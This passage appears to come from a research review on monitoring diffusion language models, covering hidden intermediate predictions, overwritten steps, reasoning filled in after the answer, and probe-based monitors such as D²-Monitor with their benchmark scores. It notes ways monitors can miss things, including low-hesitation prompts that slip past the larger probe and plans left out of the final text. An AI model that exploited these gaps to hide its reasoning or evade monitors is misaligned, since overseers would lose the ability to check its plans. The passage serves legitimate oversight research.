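Before 9 became DiffusionGemma's favoured answer to the problem about squares, the model assigned some probability to a two-digit answer, most likely 12. A second digit would push the rest of the sentence one position to the right. At step 3, Engels and colleagues found both the shifted and unshifted versions of the sentence in the predictions, with about equal probability. One step later, the predictions had settled on a single digit, and the shifted version had almost disappeared.

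None of this is visible in the output. Even an observer who can see all the predictions has to work out which tokens belong together, because the probabilities are given for each position separately, not for combinations of tokens. That was easy here because the two versions contain nearly the same words, but it would be much harder with several unrelated sentences.

Engels and colleagues found such overlaps only where the model was uncertain about spacing. They suspected the model could also hold two sentences with different meanings, but had no convincing example. The follow-up study found one by asking for a palindrome made of whole words. The model favoured "All leaves fall when leaves fall all" for the first few steps, then switched to "All for one and one for all". The second phrase's probability started near zero and rose gradually. When the researchers removed its words from the self-conditioning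 vectors, the switch didn't happen.

In this example, the model used a less likely option in its vectors without outside interference, and that option decided the final text. The process was readable in the vectors as ordinary words, though it would not have appeared in the drafts or the output. An observer who kept only the top prediction at each position would have missed the second phrase until it ranked first.

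### Steps that the model overwrites

Engels and colleagues had DiffusionGemma write a number sequence with certain 3s replaced by "Gold". Each term in the sequence depends on earlier ones, as in the Fibonacci sequence. The model often kept the 3 in its draft until the later terms had settled and then replaced it with "Gold", so the finished text lacked a number that the model had used. The replacement sometimes failed, with "Gold" remaining the second or third most likely token until the end. An autoregressive model has to keep the 3 in its internal vectors or write it in a chain of thought, and Gemini 2.5 Pro could not do the task without a chain of thought.

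An observer can easily fill the gap here because the prompt contains the rule for replacing the digit. Without such a rule, the later terms would seem unexplained. The same could happen in an ordinary solution if the model wrote down an intermediate result, used it, and then overwrote it. Engels and colleagues conclude that monitoring could in principle require the intermediate states. Their evidence that the model needed the 3 is the order in which the predictions changed. A stronger test would be to prevent the model from writing the 3 and check whether the later terms go wrong.

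Asaria and colleagues give an upper limit on how often the sampler reverses itself. In 380 of their 600 responses, the sampler returned at least one position to noise after accepting it. It did this 4,524 times in total, an average of 7.5 per response, but half of the responses had two or fewer reversals. Many reversals may be unimportant, since the same token can return at the next step. The count doesn't show how many overwritten tokens were intermediate results, as the 3 was.

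### Reasoning filled in after the answer

On easy problems, DiffusionGemma sometimes writes its reasoning after settling on an answer. The follow-up study tested this by replacing a share of the reasoning with random tokens at every denoising step and measuring how often the answer changed. The problems included trick questions, counting, difficult arithmetic and chains of several calculations. On easier problems, the answer tended to stay the same, and it had usually settled before the reasoning did. Answers to harder problems changed more often and settled only after the reasoning had.

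The finished text looks the same in both cases: steps followed by a matching answer. A monitor that assumes the steps produced the answer would be right about the hard problems but wrong about many of the easy ones. The reverse would be more worrying, because overseers mostly need to see the reasoning behind difficult plans, though more capable models will find more problems easy.

Autoregressive models can also work out an answer before they write any reasoning. This is easier to detect in a diffusion model because the denoising record shows which part of the text settled first. Timing alone isn't proof, since the vectors at undecided positions can already contain useful partial results. The experiment with random tokens is better evidence because it tests whether the answer depends on the reasoning.

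### Monitors that read the denoising steps

A monitor with access to every denoising step has information that the finished text lacks. In *Time Is a Feature* (2025), a notable share of questions had the correct answer at some intermediate step but a wrong one at the end. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) describes Prophet, a decoding method that uses correct answers that appear early. Prophet stops refining once the model gives one token a clearly higher probability than the next best, then fills in the rest in a single step. This cuts the number of steps by a factor of up to 3.4 on LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B.

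A monitor that read the intermediate predictions as text would have to read 24,576 tokens for every canvas (eight tokens for each of 256 positions over 12 steps), 96 times as many as in the finished text. A probe, which is a small classifier that reads the network's vectors directly, takes less compute.

In *Probing Functional Correctness in Diffusion Language Models*, Chiu and Liu (2026) trained linear probes to predict whether LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B would produce a correct output. The probes read the vectors at seven of the 128 steps in each run. The table gives the AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random correct output above a random incorrect one, so 0.5 is chance. The ranges cover the two models.

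| Task | First step, with every output position blank | Best later step |
|---|---|---|
| JSON output | 0.78–0.80 | about 0.04 higher |
| GSM8K (math word problems) | 0.67–0.71 | 0.78–0.82 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 0.75–0.76 | 0.84–0.87 |
| ARC (science questions) | 0.61–0.67 | 0.71–0.75 |

The first column mostly reflects how hard the question is. A probe on the autoregressive model Qwen2.5-7B did about as well on most tasks after reading only the prompt. When Chiu and Liu started five runs of the same JSON task and used the probe to choose the most promising run, accuracy didn't improve.

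The later gains are more interesting, but they may not be specific to diffusion. By the later steps, the probe uses vectors from a partly or completely written answer, while the probe on Qwen was given none of the answer. A probe applied to Qwen as it wrote might improve in the same way. The predictions are also too unreliable to act on alone. On GSM8K, the probe's predictions were correct for 73.5% of LLaDA's answers, compared with 66.3% for always predicting success.

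*D²-Monitor* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses probes to detect harmful requests. A small linear probe classifies the model's vectors at every denoising step, and the monitor counts the steps at which this probe is close to undecided, which the researchers call hesitation. If the count is too high, a larger probe examines the stretch containing those steps. The small probe scored about 30 points lower on the most hesitant cases than on the least hesitant ones, so the count is a good sign of when the larger probe is needed.

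The table shows results on WildGuardMix, a set of prompts that includes many attempts to get around safety training. The score is macro-F1, out of 100, which accounts for missed cases and false alarms for both harmful and harmless prompts.

| Model | Linear probe, last step only | Linear probe, average of all steps | D²-Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B-Base | 83.7 | 85.3 | 89.1 |
| LLaDA-8B-Instruct | 86.6 | 87.6 | 89.3 |
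| LLaDA-1.5 | 87.9 | 87.4 | 89.4 |
| LLaDA-2.0-mini | 76.1 | 79.4 | 83.5 |

Averaging over all steps helps a little on three models and hurts slightly on the fourth. Choosing the informative steps helps more. A larger probe that reads only the last step scores between 77.6 and 87.0, so the advantage doesn't come from size alone. D²-Monitor has fewer than a million parameters, but on most of the models it scores close to Llama-Guard-3-1B, a separate billion-parameter language model that scores 89.9 after training on the same data.

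The probes do much worse on unfamiliar data. For LLaDA-8B-Instruct, D²-Monitor scores 90.1 on ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, when trained on that dataset, but only 75.3 when trained on WildGuardMix. Llama-Guard also drops, from 90.4 to 80.4, but scores higher in both cases. An attacker might also find prompts that cause little hesitation and so never reach the larger probe.

In all these datasets, the label describes the user's request, not the model's reasoning. D²-Monitor therefore shows that denoising steps contain useful information about whether a prompt is harmful. It doesn't test whether a probe could detect a plan that the model works out during denoising and leaves out of its text. Testing that would require a model with a known hidden plan, such as one trained to conceal part of its reasoning.

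Other monitors look for false statements by tracking how the model's uncertainty changes from step to step. *TRE* (2026) calculates a score directly from the entropies, while *DeMTS* (2026) and *DynHD* (2026) train detectors on them. However, Asaria and colleagues found that in DiffusionGemma, the entropy of tokens when the sampler first accepted them predicted correctness on math (AUC 0.75) but not on factual questions (AUC 0.47, no better than chance). A detector that tracks uncertainty through the whole process may do better than one that checks a single moment, but it could still miss errors that the model is confident about throughout.

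### Models without an autoregressive parent

DiffusionGemma started from Gemma 4's finished weights and was then trained on less than 10% as many tokens as Gemma 4. It may therefore have inherited some of its readability from Gemma 4. In the follow-up study, classifiers that detect 56 concepts in Gemma 4's internal vectors mostly worked on DiffusionGemma without retraining, and so did methods for steering the model by adding a vector. Researchers would not have these ready-made tools for a model trained from scratch.

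A diffusion model's origin may affect how it works internally. Chiu and Liu found that on math, code and science questions, the most informative layers in Dream were in about the same range as in Qwen2.5, the autoregressive model it started from. On JSON, Dream's most informative layers shifted much lower during denoising. LLaDA, which did not start from an autoregressive model, did not show this shift. But Dream and LLaDA also differ in architecture, data and decoding order, so the comparison can't establish that their origins caused the difference.

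Models trained from scratch may also depend less on the order of the text. *Thinking Out of Order* (2026) asked models to give the answer before the reasoning. Relative to the usual order, accuracy fell by up to 67% for autoregressive models but by at most 4% for masked diffusion models trained from scratch. The diffusion models filled in difficult tokens later, wherever they appeared in the text. The advantage did not hold for long outputs or when all the tokens were about equally difficult. Where it holds, a reader can infer even less about the order of reasoning from the order of the words.

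DiffusionGemma builds its vectors from token embeddings, which is why a short list of tokens can replace them. A model that passes on the network's last vector directly, as in Jo and colleagues' loopholing method, has no such built-in connection to words. Engels and colleagues also warn that a large amount of reinforcement learning on final results could make the vectors harder to read. DiffusionGemma's vectors are still readable after some reinforcement learning, but Engels and colleagues tested only the finished model, so their results don't show whether that stage made the vectors less readable.

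A larger canvas alone could change the results. With a canvas of 4,096 positions, a model could denoise an average-length DiffusionGemma response at once instead of in 16 parts. No finished text would then separate one part of the reasoning from the next. The monitorability tests on DiffusionGemma don't cover that case.
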